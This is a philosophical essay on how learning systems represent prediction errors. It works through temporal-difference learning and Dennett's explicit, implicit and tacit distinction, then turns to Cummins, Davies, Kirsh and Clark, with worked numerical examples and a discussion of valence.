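# Explicit, implicit and tacit representation of error in learning systems

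## Learning from error, and what it means to represent one

Many learning systems, animal and artificial, improve by correcting errors. An error here is the signed difference between what the system predicted or aimed at and what it got. A system may hold the error in a dedicated variable, hold only other quantities from which the error follows, or retain no trace of it except a lasting change in how the system behaves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit representation can be used to describe these cases. The distinction matters to the philosophy of mind because of valence, the positive or negative character of a mental state. A signal that things have gone better or worse than predicted seems a natural candidate for what makes a state good or bad, and it may matter whether the system contains that signal or only behaves as if it did.

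### The temporal-difference error

The best-studied error of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error when its only instruction is a number, the reward, after each step. Reward scores what has just happened, while the predicted value of a situation (a "state", written s) is a forecast of how much reward the agent will collect from there on. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers, illustrates the difference with making coffee. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it is necessary for making the coffee, which is rewarding to drink. Forecasts usually give distant reward less weight than near reward, and the discount rate γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, each further step of delay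 multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9.

An agent could correct its forecasts by waiting until everything has played out and comparing the total with the prediction. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. One step after leaving s, the agent has an actual reward r and finds itself in a new state s', for which it already has a prediction V(s'). Put together, r + γV(s') is a better-informed estimate of what V(s) should have been, and it serves as the target. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, the standard textbook treatment, define the TD error as the target minus the old prediction:

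δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The agent then updates its prediction by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

where the arrow means "replace the left side with the right" and the learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in one go.

Suppose the agent predicts a value of 0.4 for state s. It takes a step, receives a reward of 0.2 and lands in state s', which has a predicted value of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. The error δ is 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25, so the step went better than predicted. With α = 0.1, V(s) rises by 0.025 to 0.425. If the same step happened again, with V(s') unchanged, the error would be 0.225, and each repetition would close another tenth of the remaining gap. Neuroscientists call a brain signal that has the same role as δ a reward prediction error. The best-known example is the firing of dopamine neurons.

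The agent can compute the error in its prediction for s only one step later, and it measures that error against another prediction, which may also be wrong. Sutton and Barto give the example of a commuter who leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes on the road. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. With minutes as the reward and no discounting, the TD error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5. The next leg also takes 10 minutes and ends with 3 predicted to go, so its error is 10 + 3 − 10 = 3. The last leg takes the 3 minutes expected, so its error is 0. The errors add up to 8, which is how far the original prediction of 15 minutes fell short of the 23 that the rest of the drive took. Sutton and Barto prove that this holds in general, with discounting added, as long as the predictions don't change during the episode.

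The commuter's errors are positive even though they are bad news. A positive δ means more of the predicted quantity than expected, and here that quantity is time in traffic. (Sutton and Barto note that the rewards would be made negative for an agent that had to minimise travel time.) We therefore can't tell from the sign of an error whether a state is good unless we also know what quantity is being predicted.

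A system can also make this update without computing δ. *Temporal Differences*, a textbook section on rolling averages, writes this kind of rule in two algebraically equal forms. One adds α times the error to the old estimate. The other blends the old estimate with the new value, in proportions 1 − α and α. With the numbers above, the blend is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.425. A program that uses the second form gets the same estimate but never holds the error, 0.25. So knowing a system's update rule is not enough to know whether its error is anywhere inside it.

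### Activations and weights

A small program can keep its predictions in a table, but a neural network keeps them in a less convenient form. The network consists of simple connected units. Each unit produces a number that depends on the numbers it receives, each multiplied by the strength of the connection it arrives on. The units' momentary values are called activations. The connection strengths, which last from one input to the next, are called weights.

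The smallest network that could hold the prediction for s has one input unit connected to one output unit by a weight of 0.4. The input unit's activation is 1 whenever the agent is in s, so the output unit's activation is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is the predicted value. The weight remains after the agent leaves s and the activation ends. Learning changes the weight to 0.425, and from then on every visit to s produces a prediction of 0.425.

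A network with frozen weights can still adapt to experience, provided that all of that experience is in the input. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the activations it receives. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed transformer weights by hand so that each layer performs one step of a variant of TD learning. The input is a record of states and rewards, plus one state to evaluate. Part of the activations stores the running value estimates. Each layer adds to every estimate a weighted sum of the TD errors over the whole record, and the next layer starts from the corrected estimates. They ran a 15-layer version on 300 randomly generated tasks with different rewards and dynamics, using the same weights throughout, and its estimates got more accurate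 as the record got longer. They also proved that these weights minimise a pretraining loss, which explains why training arrived at them in their experiments.

An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes a transformer with simplified attention whose successive layers are equivalent to repeated TD updates of a list of value-predicting weights. These weights are separate from the network's own and exist only in the sense that the activations change as if such a list were being revised. In the earlier example, one layer might carry 0.4 as its estimate for s and the next 0.425. Once the input is over, both estimates are gone and the network's connections are unchanged. A network can therefore learn without changing its weights, so an account of where errors are represented has to consider activations as well as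 weights.

### Representing a quantity

None of this yet shows that anything in these systems represents an error. Discussing representation requires the distinction between vehicle and content that Egan (2018) draws at the start of *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that does the representing. The content is how the vehicle represents things as being, which determines the conditions under which it is accurate. A pattern of charge in a memory chip, a neuron's firing rate and the ink marks "0.25" are very different vehicles that could all carry the content that the last step went better than predicted by 0.25. A representation has its effects through its vehicle. In Egan's example of an adding machine, two physical states cause a third. The machine adds because, under a suitable mapping from states to numbers, the third state always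 stands for the sum of the numbers that the first two stand for.

Computing a quantity requires less than representing it. A stone dropped from a tower falls ½gt² in t seconds, or about 19.6 metres in the first two if air resistance is negligible. It moves in accordance with the equation, but no part of it stands for the time or the distance. Whether the stone computes the distance is a matter of dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) starts from the ordinary view that calculators compute and rocks don't, and examines what the difference rests on. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, discuss an attractive account of computation which implies that every deterministic physical system, including the stone, computes some function. Even if the stone does compute the distance, it has no state that could be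 mistaken, and philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports. If wind makes the stone land late, the error is in the equation someone used to describe its fall. Similarly, a learning system whose predictions shift by exactly the amount the TD rule prescribes might be conforming to the rule without representing any of the quantities in it.

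One influential account of representation, due to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, looks to the consumer of a representation, which is the process that uses it and whose success depends on its being accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a beaver that slaps its tail on the water. Nearby beavers dive for cover, and diving has helped beavers survive because, often enough, the slap coincided with danger. That is why the slap means danger, and why a slap when there is no danger is a false alarm. In a program that stores δ, the consumer is the step that multiplies the stored number by α and adds the result to V(s). This step improves the prediction only if the number is right. If a fault turned 0.25 into −0.25, the stored number would be wrong, and the update would therefore lower the prediction to 0.375, further from the target of 0.65 than before.

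Egan doesn't think such facts settle what a state represents. She is a realist about vehicles but holds that content depends in part on what the scientist wants to explain. The state that triggers a frog's tongue might represent a fly if the scientist is studying the frog's place in its environment, or a small dark moving thing if the scientist is studying how the frog's eyes work. This raises a difficulty for any theory that bases valence on content, because whether a pain is bad surely doesn't depend on the interests of the person studying it.

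### Valence and grounding

*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) describes valence as the good or bad aspect common to pains, pleasures, emotions, desires and moods. When the left foot hurts, valence is what makes the experience unpleasant, while another part of the experience locates the damage in the foot. Theorists disagree about what sort of state valence is, and Carruthers defends one of the two leading theories. It is fairly settled, though, that valence feeds into decisions, drives the learning of values and attracts attention.

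The last of these roles implies that valence need not be conscious. In Carruthers's example, someone proofreading an article reads the word "island" and is suddenly lost in thoughts of tropical fish. The word had unconsciously stirred memories of a Caribbean holiday, and their positive valence drew attention to them, which made them conscious. If that is right, the memories had valence before the person felt it. Valence is the same property in conscious and unconscious states, but it is felt only when the state is conscious. So even if an error signal gives a state its valence, it doesn't follow that the system feels anything.

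Valence also seems to be different from error. On Carruthers's account, when an apple tastes better than expected, the valence comes first, as the pleasure of the taste. The error signal follows when the pleasure exceeds the expectation, and it raises the value that the person attaches to apples. The claim that an error could ground valence is stronger than the claim that the two are connected. In the philosophical sense, one thing grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. A falling barometer accompanies a storm, and warm, moist air helps to cause one, but it is a storm only in virtue of its violent wind and rain.

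Experiments are good at finding the weaker relations, such as correlation and causation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the activations of the language model Llama 3 70B that correlated with TD errors (r = 0.58) while the model worked on a simple reward task. The model did worse when they switched the feature off, which is evidence that the feature helps produce the behaviour. Suppose someone did the same for valence and showed that an error signal rises and falls with how good an animal feels, and that blocking the signal dulls the feeling. The signal might still be only one cause of the feeling. For the signal to ground the feeling, the state would have to be positive because the error is present and plays the role it does, with nothing further needed.

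The worked update gives three cases to compare. In the first, the system stores δ = 0.25 in a separate variable, and the learning step reads it from there. In the second, a network's activations include the prediction 0.4 and the target 0.65 but not the difference, 0.25, although a single subtraction would yield it. In the third, the step is over, the activations are gone, and the only remaining trace of the error is a weight that has changed from 0.4 to 0.425. The question for each case is whether an error present only in that way could give a state its valence.

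## Dennett's distinction between explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett drew his distinction in "Styles of Mental Representation", a 1983 paper he reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He wanted to identify the ways computers represent things, hoping to find the same ways in people.

Dennett was arguing against the assumption that a mind must have something like a written copy of whatever it knows and acts on. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the most developed form of this view. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) explains that, on their view, a system represents a content explicitly if a distinct physical unit encodes it by its syntax, roughly as a sentence does by its words and their order. Fodor later summarized the view as "No intentional causation without explicit representation", meaning that a thought can make someone do something only if a token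 with the content of that thought is present in the system.

Dennett believed that cognitive science had paid too much attention to explicit representations. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this happened because programmers work with explicit representations, which makes them the most obvious thing to find in a computer and then to look for in a mind.

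An argument of Gilbert Ryle's implies that a system can't rely on explicit representations alone. Suppose that doing anything intelligently required consulting a rule first. People can consult rules well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one, so consulting a rule intelligently would require consulting a further rule, and so on without end. Someone who explains intelligence this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, "has simply pushed back the problem". At some point a system must do the right thing without consulting a rule, because of how it was built or trained. Fodor accepts this for rules and, as Steiner notes, lets hardwired processes operate on the explicit representations. Dennett went further and counted such built-in know-how as a style of representation in its own right, one that the explicit style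 depends on.

### Explicit, implicit and potentially explicit

According to Spitzer, Dennett defines an explicit representation as a physical object, stored in the system, that has content under some scheme of interpretation and that the system can interpret and use. If someone scratched "0.25" on a computer's case, the mark would have content for us, but it would not be an explicit representation for the program running inside, because the computer cannot read it.

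The definition doesn't mention consciousness. Steiner points out that the visual system processes a great deal of information that can never become conscious, and thinks that much of what we process unconsciously is probably explicit. Some philosophers do link explicitness to consciousness, including O'Brien and Opie (1999) in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, but the link needs an argument because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "explicit".

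For Dennett, a system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it explicitly represents. In Spitzer's example, someone who explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if they have never thought about Eeyore's ears.

The definition covers far more than any system could work out. Suppose a computer stores the rules of chess. The rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, so the computer implicitly represents the answer. But there are too many possible games for it ever to search enough of them to find out. Dennett therefore distinguished implicit content from potentially explicit content, which a system can turn into an explicit token, whether or not it has done so. The fact about Eeyore's ears is both implicit and potentially explicit for anyone who can combine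 two sentences, while the answer about White is only implicit.

A content can also be potentially explicit without being implicit. A pocket calculator that has not yet been given 317 + 458 holds no token of the answer, but it will produce "775" when someone enters the sum. The answer is not implicit, because the calculator stores no axioms of arithmetic from which it would follow. What is implicit in a system depends only on what the system stores, while what is potentially explicit also depends on its machinery. Two programs that store the same thousand sentences implicitly represent the same things, but if one stops after three steps of inference and the other after thirty, much less is potentially explicit in the first.

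Neither category takes account of how much work the system would have to do to produce the token, which is how the cognitive scientist David Kirsh measured explicitness. In both categories, a consequence that the system hasn't drawn has no vehicle of its own, and this matters for causal explanation. The stored premises can affect what the system does, but the conclusion itself can't until the system has produced it.

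### The pocket calculator

Dennett asks whether a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic explicitly, implicitly or tacitly, and it is his main example of tacit representation. When someone enters 2 + 2, the calculator shows 4 because engineers arranged its circuits so that its output conforms to arithmetic. It doesn't look up a stored rule or derive the answer from other stored truths. Dennett, quoted by Spitzer, calls this ability a "dispositional competence to produce explicit answers to explicit questions".

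Dennett grants that the calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and various interim results. For example, a device that adds 27 and 15 column by column might briefly hold the 12 it gets from 7 + 5 before it carries the 1. So the same device can represent particular numbers explicitly and have only tacit know-how about what to do with them. Asking whether it "represents arithmetic explicitly" therefore combines several questions.

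Spitzer contrasts this calculator with one that works from a lookup table. In the table, the entry for 2 + 2 would be an explicit representation, because the device finds the entry and uses it to give its answer. To cover every sum of two numbers of up to eight digits, the table would need 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ entries. The two calculators would give the same answers, so we could tell them apart only by looking inside, or perhaps by their speed. The lookup table would still depend on tacit representation, because the circuit that finds the right entry is not itself an entry, and this stops Ryle's regress after one step.

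Spitzer generalizes from the example to a definition that Dennett's paper leaves rather undeveloped. A tacit representation is the structure that gives a system some disposition. Although this structure is as physical as the lookup table, the system doesn't use it as a representation. The calculator adds because of how its circuitry is built, but it doesn't look up how to add in that circuitry.

### The chess program and its queen

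Dennett's other well-known example comes from the designer of a chess program, who complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, nothing in the program had that content or anything close to it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from this passage and argues that it could describe several different machines.

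Content can be explicit in a running system even if it appears nowhere in the text of the program, and Cummins insists that we look for representations in the running system. Suppose a chess program, which he calls CHESS, has a rule that in certain circumstances it should set itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances regularly come up early in the game, the system will regularly construct the goal of deploying the queen at that stage, although no line of the program mentions the queen. Similarly, a learning program may produce a numerical error every time it runs, even though none is written in its text.

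Cummins sets that case aside as boring and turns to what he calls inexplicit information, which a system has even though no symbol in it has that information as its content. He allows information to be false. Some inexplicit information is implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its steps. For example, a system for finding faults in circuits might never check the capacitors until it has verified the power supply. When it executes the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is all right, even if it has stored nothing to that effect, because it could not have reached that instruction otherwise. Programmers rely on such facts all the time.

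CHESS could get its queen out early for a similar reason, even if it considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move. Suppose its designer wrote the move-scoring routine with the later parts of the game in mind, so that aggressive moves score highly. Few opening moves are aggressive, so few score well, and the system soon considers the queen. In effect, it treats only a queen move as acceptable, without ever representing early deployment as a goal.

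Other information depends partly on the environment. Cummins imagines giving someone directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions carry the information that he lives at a certain place, and someone who followed them and ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain that they were wrong. But nobody could deduce his address from the directions and the starting point without following them, on the ground or on a detailed map. The information is not implicit in Dennett's sense, because the directions don't imply it. CHESS might be similar. If its tactics for controlling the centre are poor, good opponents will keep creating positions in which it can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins says it would then be misleading to report that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, because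 that goal is the opponent's.

Cummins cares most about the case in which the program does contain an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. He denies that CHESS then believes it should do so, although that description seems natural, because he thinks that executing a rule is different from representing it. CHESS represents the positions of the pieces. It stores them, can use them as premises in its reasoning and, if it can learn, can test them against evidence. It does none of this with the instruction about the queen, but only carries it out. Similarly, a rubber band "executes" the rule that it should stretch when pulled, but nobody thinks it knows the rule.

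Cummins grants that the instruction may be written down somewhere, for instance in a file on the computer's disk. But the system that reads the file is the interpreter, the program that takes in the text of other programs and carries them out. The file is data for the interpreter, not for the chess player that the interpreter brings into being. If engineers built CHESS directly in hardware, it would play exactly as before without a file or an interpreter. A token can therefore be explicit for one system and not for another that runs on the same machine, so to determine whether an error is explicit, we have to specify the system.

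Cummins compares two ways of repairing appliances to show that the difference has effects. A novice remembers that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and works out that checking the plug would be a good idea. An expert has the rule "if it doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in" and checks at once. The novice is slower and makes different mistakes. Cummins thinks they also know different things, because the expert knows what to do and the novice has to figure it out. In his view, the expert's rule isn't knowledge if it becomes an instruction that a system executes without having it in memory.

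Cummins still considers instructions important. A system has its representations only because it executes instructions that create them, and what it knows affects what it does only through the instructions it executes. This is close to Dennett's view that explicit representation depends on something tacit. They disagree about what to call the tacit part, which Cummins is willing to describe as information in the system, but not as knowledge or belief, "even tacit knowledge or belief".

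### Whether tacit representation is representation

One complaint about Dennett's notion of tacit representation is that it is ambiguous. To say that the calculator tacitly represents arithmetic might mean only that someone designed it to conform to arithmetic. In that sense a stone arch represents the laws of statics, because a mason who knew how to build arches made it conform to them, though no part of the arch stands for a law. Or it might mean that some separable part of the system holds the rule, as a line of the program does in the last version of CHESS, and that the system acts on that part without reading it. The second claim is much stronger, and Dennett's description of the calculator doesn't settle which he is making.

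Skills raise the same problem. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* cites a rule that cyclists apparently conform to, which is to steer so that the curvature of their path is proportional to the angle of their unbalance divided by the square of their speed. A cyclist who tips by the same angle at twice the speed should therefore curve only a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule. They may unconsciously follow it the way a cook follows a recipe, or they may merely conform to it the way a falling stone conforms to ½gt², in which case their "tacit representation" of the rule is not a representation at all.

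Several people have preferred not to use the term "representation" so broadly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots in which layers of control connected sensing to action with no central model of the world. In a passage that Spitzer quotes, he rejected the suggestion that the robots had implicit representations, because these would differ from standard representations "in too many ways". The philosopher William Ramsey reaches a similar conclusion about much of cognitive science. According to Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, Ramsey accepts only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind as genuine. He thinks that other things researchers call representations are more like receptors, or links in a causal chain.

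Spitzer defends the idea of tacit representation using Fred Dretske's account, which requires a representation to carry information about what it represents and to have the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, because fire reliably causes it, but it doesn't represent fire, because informing anyone about fire is not its function. Spitzer argues that tacit representations meet both conditions. A swimmer who has learned to do a flip-turn has gained information about how to do one, and a calculator's circuitry contains information about how to do arithmetic. The circuitry also has the right function, because engineers designed it for that. In animals, natural selection can provide the function instead. A female cricket finds a male by his song, partly because the tube that carries sound to her ears is tuned to the song of her own species. Andy Clark thought she did this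 without anything worth calling an internal representation, but Spitzer replies that her body tacitly represents how to find a mate.

The defence is weakest on information. On Dretske's account, a state carries information about something if the state varies with that thing in a lawlike way. But the calculator's circuitry is the same whether the question is 2 + 2 or 7 + 5, and the truths of arithmetic never change, so neither can vary with the other. Spitzer meets the condition by openly switching to an everyday sense of "information". In that sense, however, the claim that know-how involves information is close to what the critics dispute.

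The argument about function also has a gap. Engineers gave the circuitry the function of adding, but it doesn't follow that they gave it the function of carrying information about how to add. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and one that pumps badly is malfunctioning, but it isn't carrying false information about how to pump. On Millikan's account, a representation needs a consumer that relies on its being accurate, and no part of the calculator reads its adding circuit. So Spitzer gives good reason to think that built-in know-how is real and explains behaviour, which Cummins would also accept, but a weaker reason to call it representation.

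Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge avoids some of this trouble because it is about causes. He set it out in "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory" (1987), building on a proposal by Gareth Evans. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred simple sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately. Another might have a separate state for each of the twenty words, which is at work whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing that word. Both speakers understand all hundred sentences, but if the second forgets what a name means, they stop understanding ten sentences at once, while the first can lose sentences one at a time. For Davies, a speaker tacitly knows a rule if a single state is the common cause of all the transitions that the rule covers.

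The same test separates the two calculators. There are 100 ways to add one digit to another. If we damage one entry in a lookup table, the device gets one of them wrong. If we damage the circuit that carries the 1, the device gets all 45 sums that come to 10 or more wrong. Only the calculator with the circuit tacitly knows a general rule about carrying, although both gave identical answers before the damage. This gives "tacit" a meaning that an experiment can check, and it doesn't require any part of the system to read the circuit. The test also distinguishes the chess programs. An instruction to deploy the queen early passes because the same instruction operates in every game. If opponents keep drawing the queen out instead, the common cause lies partly outside the program, so the program has no tacit knowledge of such a rule.

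Davies's test applies only to inputs and outputs that already have content, as sentences and sums do. Without that restriction, a stone would count as tacitly knowing that it falls ½gt² in time t, because gravity is the common cause of all its falls. The account therefore explains what tacit knowledge of a rule requires beyond behaving as if one knew it, but not where content comes from.

### Single events and standing abilities

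Adding, cycling and understanding a language are lasting abilities. The calculator keeps its ability to add even when it is switched off. An error, however, happens once, on a particular step, with a particular sign and size, so it isn't obvious that "tacit" can apply to such an event.

Dennett allowed for tacit representations that come and go. His example is an automatic lift that switches between one program for working days and another for nights and weekends. While the weekend program runs, the lift handles every call in a way that suits a weekend, though it need not contain any token that means "it is the weekend". This tacit representation is temporary, but it is still an ability, which the lift exercises over many calls.

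The power supply in Cummins's circuit tester comes closer to what we would need. When the system reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has information about one power supply that it tested a moment ago. Suppose a learner built on the same plan compares the target of 0.65 with its prediction of 0.4, and goes to a routine for raising predictions only if the target is higher. While it executes that routine, the flow of control carries the information that this step went better than predicted, even if the system has stored no error. But the size of the error, 0.25, isn't implicit in the flow of control, and once the routine ends the system may have no trace of the sign either.

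A single event is harder to fit into Davies's account. A common cause must be shared by several transitions, so what a system tacitly knows is always general. Spitzer's version has the same consequence, because she assigns knowledge of facts to explicit and implicit representation and reserves tacit representation for know-how. It is a fact that a prediction was too low by 0.25 on one occasion. A system could tacitly represent how to predict, or how to correct a prediction. To say that it tacitly represents that one error, we would have to extend the term beyond know-how or find an ability that amounts to having made the error.

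## Kirsh's criterion: how much work it takes to use the information

Dennett's categories group together conclusions that take very different amounts of work to derive. Someone who knows the premises about Eeyore can conclude in one easy step that he has ears, while someone who knows the axioms of geometry might need a month to prove a hard theorem. Both conclusions are implicit and potentially explicit until the person derives them.

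Kirsh's "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990) starts from the idea that computation makes implicit information explicit. When we work out that the cube root of 125 is 5, we move from a description that isn't explicitly about 5 to one that is. Both pick out the same number, but we can do more with the numeral "5" right away. On this view, the amount of computation still needed is a natural measure of how far the information is from being explicit.

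### The model of the printed word

Our idea of explicitness comes from language. To say something explicitly is to put it into words, so when we ask whether a mind or machine represents something explicitly, we tend to look inside it for something like a written word. As Steiner reports, Kirsh identified four properties of written words that we should hesitate to assume in mental representations:

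- Location: a word is visible and occupies a definite place.
- Movability: a word keeps its meaning when it moves to another context (apart from words like "here" and "I").
- Determinate meaning: a word means something definite.
- Availability: people who know the language get the meaning directly, without having to translate or interpret.

On an ordinary page, information has a definite place and meaning and is immediately available to anyone who can read it, so we never have to decide which of these properties makes it explicit. Kirsh argued that our intuitions about explicitness are inconsistent, and some cases have one property without another. Suppose a letter is in cipher and the recipient has the key but needs an hour to decode it. Every character has a definite place and, given the key, a definite meaning, so the message is explicit if we judge by location but not if we judge by availability.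 A picture of three dots has the opposite combination. We see at a glance that there are three, but the number isn't located at any one dot.

*Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, by Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), uses Kirsh's names for two ways of judging whether information is explicit, the structural view and the process view. Kirsh gave priority to the process view. In a passage that Steiner quotes, he wrote that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed".

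### Four conditions and constant time

Kirsh replaced the four properties of words with four conditions about use, which Steiner lists. One is that a reader can easily separate the vehicles from each other. Someone who sees the letters NOWHERE must first decide whether they make one word or two. It must also be trivial to tell which symbol a vehicle is and what it means. In many typefaces a capital I looks like a small l, so the reader has to work out from context which it is.

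Kirsh also requires that the reader can take in the symbol in constant time and that the symbol fits within the reader's span of attention. His remaining condition is that what a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. For example, someone who sees the numeral 91 can immediately write down the next number, but most people have to calculate to find that 91 is 7 × 13. For them, the numeral explicitly encodes the number but not its factors.

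In computer science, a task takes constant time if there is a fixed limit on the number of steps it needs, however large the input. Taking the top card from a deck is one step whether the deck has 52 cards or 520. Finding the queen of hearts in a shuffled deck does not take constant time. On average you have to turn over about half the cards, so a deck ten times as large takes about ten times as long. Searching an alphabetical list is faster, because you can look at the middle name, rule out the half that can't contain the name you want, and repeat. A thousand names take about 10 looks and a million take about 20. The number of looks still grows with the list, so this search doesn't take constant time either.

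A task that always takes exactly a year takes constant time, so constant time can be long. The term describes how the work grows across a family of inputs. It is awkward to apply to a single representation, because any one calculation that finishes takes some fixed number of steps. Chess, for example, has a finite number of possible positions, so a program could technically work out in constant time whether White can force a win, even though no computer could finish the search. Kirsh's condition must therefore also require the limit on steps to be low. The requirement about attention span presumably helps, but we can't use computer science to determine how low the limit must be.

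### Five and the fifth root of 3125

Kirsh also described explicitness as a matter of degree, with no cutoff. The less computation a creature has to do to extract information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes that information for that creature. His example compares the numeral 5 with the expression "the fifth root of 3125". Both refer to five, but the creature has to calculate the root before it knows which number the expression means.

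Suppose a creature that can multiply and compare numbers is looking for the fifth root of 3,125. It knows that the answer is a whole number, so it tries 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn and gets 32, 243, 1,024 and 3,125. Each fifth power takes four multiplications, so the creature needs 16 multiplications and four comparisons. Kirsh's harder example is the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125, which is also 5. With the same method, each trial takes 16 multiplications, so the total is 64, many of them with much longer numbers. For this creature, the numeral is the most explicit encoding of five, followed by the fifth root and then the seventeenth root.

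Suppose another creature has memorised the powers of five up to 5¹⁷. It can find either number on its list and read off the answer, so for this creature both expressions are almost as explicit as the numeral. The expressions are the same, but the creature already did the work when it learned the list.

A better method can have a similar effect. If a whole number's fifth power ends in 5, the number itself must end in 5. A creature that knows this can rule out 2, 3 and 4 without multiplying anything. It can also rule out 15, because 15⁵ (759,375) is far too large, and that leaves 5. How much computation a creature has to do therefore depends on which methods it has as well as which facts it remembers.

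### Degrees of explicitness and the choice of reader

On Kirsh's account, explicitness comes in degrees. Cases that need one step, sixteen steps or a million fall between the numeral, which a reader takes in immediately, and a chess problem that nobody could ever search. Dennett defines an explicit representation as a token that is present and that the system can read, and this definition has no such scale.

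People's behavior sometimes shows how much work it takes to use information. In an experiment Kirsh published in 1995, people added up the value of coins in pictures. They were faster and made fewer mistakes when they could use their hands than when they had to keep them still. The pictures contained the same information in both conditions, but it took more effort to extract without pointing or counting on one's fingers. People also rearrange things to make information easier to use. In another of Kirsh's examples, a cook lays slices of food out in lines instead of heaps, because it is easier to judge how many are left from the length of a line than from the volume of a heap.

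Time is only a rough measure of computation, however, because some systems, including human vision, do many operations at once. We can usually see at a glance which of twenty bars in a chart is the tallest, but we have to go through a list of twenty numbers one by one. Kirsh concluded that the same content might be explicit when someone sees it and less explicit when they read it. Practice also makes a difference. An experienced wine taster may immediately recognise something that a beginner could identify only by careful comparison, if at all.

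Explicitness is therefore relative to a reader. Cummins had already shown that a file could be explicit for one program and not for another on the same machine, because only one of them read it. Kirsh's criterion also allows explicitness to differ between two readers of the same token. Specifying the reader is important because a sufficiently powerful one could recover almost anything. A detective might infer from the mud on someone's boots which field they had crossed, but that wouldn't mean that the boots explicitly represent the field, or that their owner could work it out. For the question of what a system represents explicitly, the relevant reader is the part of the system that uses the information, not an outside observer or a probe (a separate program that researchers train to read a network's activations).

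### Clark's two dimensions

Clark (1992), in *The Presence of a Symbol*, drew on Kirsh's work to address the dispute over whether the brain contains symbols. Supporters of the classical view insisted that it does, and many connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, were pleased to find none. Clark thought both sides were unclear about what a symbol is, because whether a system contains a structured code depends partly on the processes that use it.

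According to Steiner, Clark replaced the single scale from implicit to explicit with two dimensions, which measure how easily a system can use the information and in how many ways. Some people can remember a phone number only when they have the phone in their hand. They can then dial it easily, but they can't write it on a form or tell it to a friend. In contrast, someone who reads an article slowly in a foreign language with a dictionary has to work hard to get the information, but can then discuss it, act on it or combine it with other things they know. Kirsh's measure rates the phone number as highly explicit because dialing it takes little computation, whereas Clark's account also considers how few other uses the person can make of it.

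Adding a dimension means we can't always say which of two contents is more explicit. If one is easier to use and the other has more uses, we can't rank them overall without deciding how to weigh ease against variety. That seems acceptable to me in a description of how minds work, but it makes explicitness harder to use as a threshold for anything else.

Clark also disagrees with Kirsh about whether explicit information needs a vehicle of its own. Suppose a network has two input units and one output unit, with connection weights of 2 and 1. If the inputs are 1 and 1, the output is 2 + 1 = 3. If they are 1 and −1, it is 2 − 1 = 1. Both answers depend on both weights, so neither has a weight to itself. To change the second answer to 5 and keep the first at 3, learning would have to change both weights, to 4 and −1. Cognitive scientists call storing several things in the same connections superpositional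 storage.

The network can produce either answer in a single quick pass. If explicitness depends only on how easily and in how many ways a system can use information, then information stored this way can be explicit before the system uses it, even though no separate part of the system carries it. Steiner attributes this position to Clark and the philosopher Hugh Clapin, but reads Kirsh as still requiring a distinct vehicle. That reading fits Kirsh's condition that readers can easily separate one vehicle from another, which two weights that together carry two answers don't meet. Kirsh's measure of computation alone would still give both answers a high score for explicitness, so his conditions and his measure can give different results.

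### Hadley's objection: sentences would not be explicit

In "The Explicit-Implicit Distinction" (1995), Robert Hadley denied that Kirsh had shown our ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" to be seriously confused or inconsistent. This seems fair, at least for the examples above. The letter in cipher shows that one sign of explicitness can be present without another, but people can use a word consistently even if the signs that it applies don't always occur together. Kirsh's criterion doesn't depend on ordinary usage being confused, though, since it may be useful either way to measure how much work information takes to extract.

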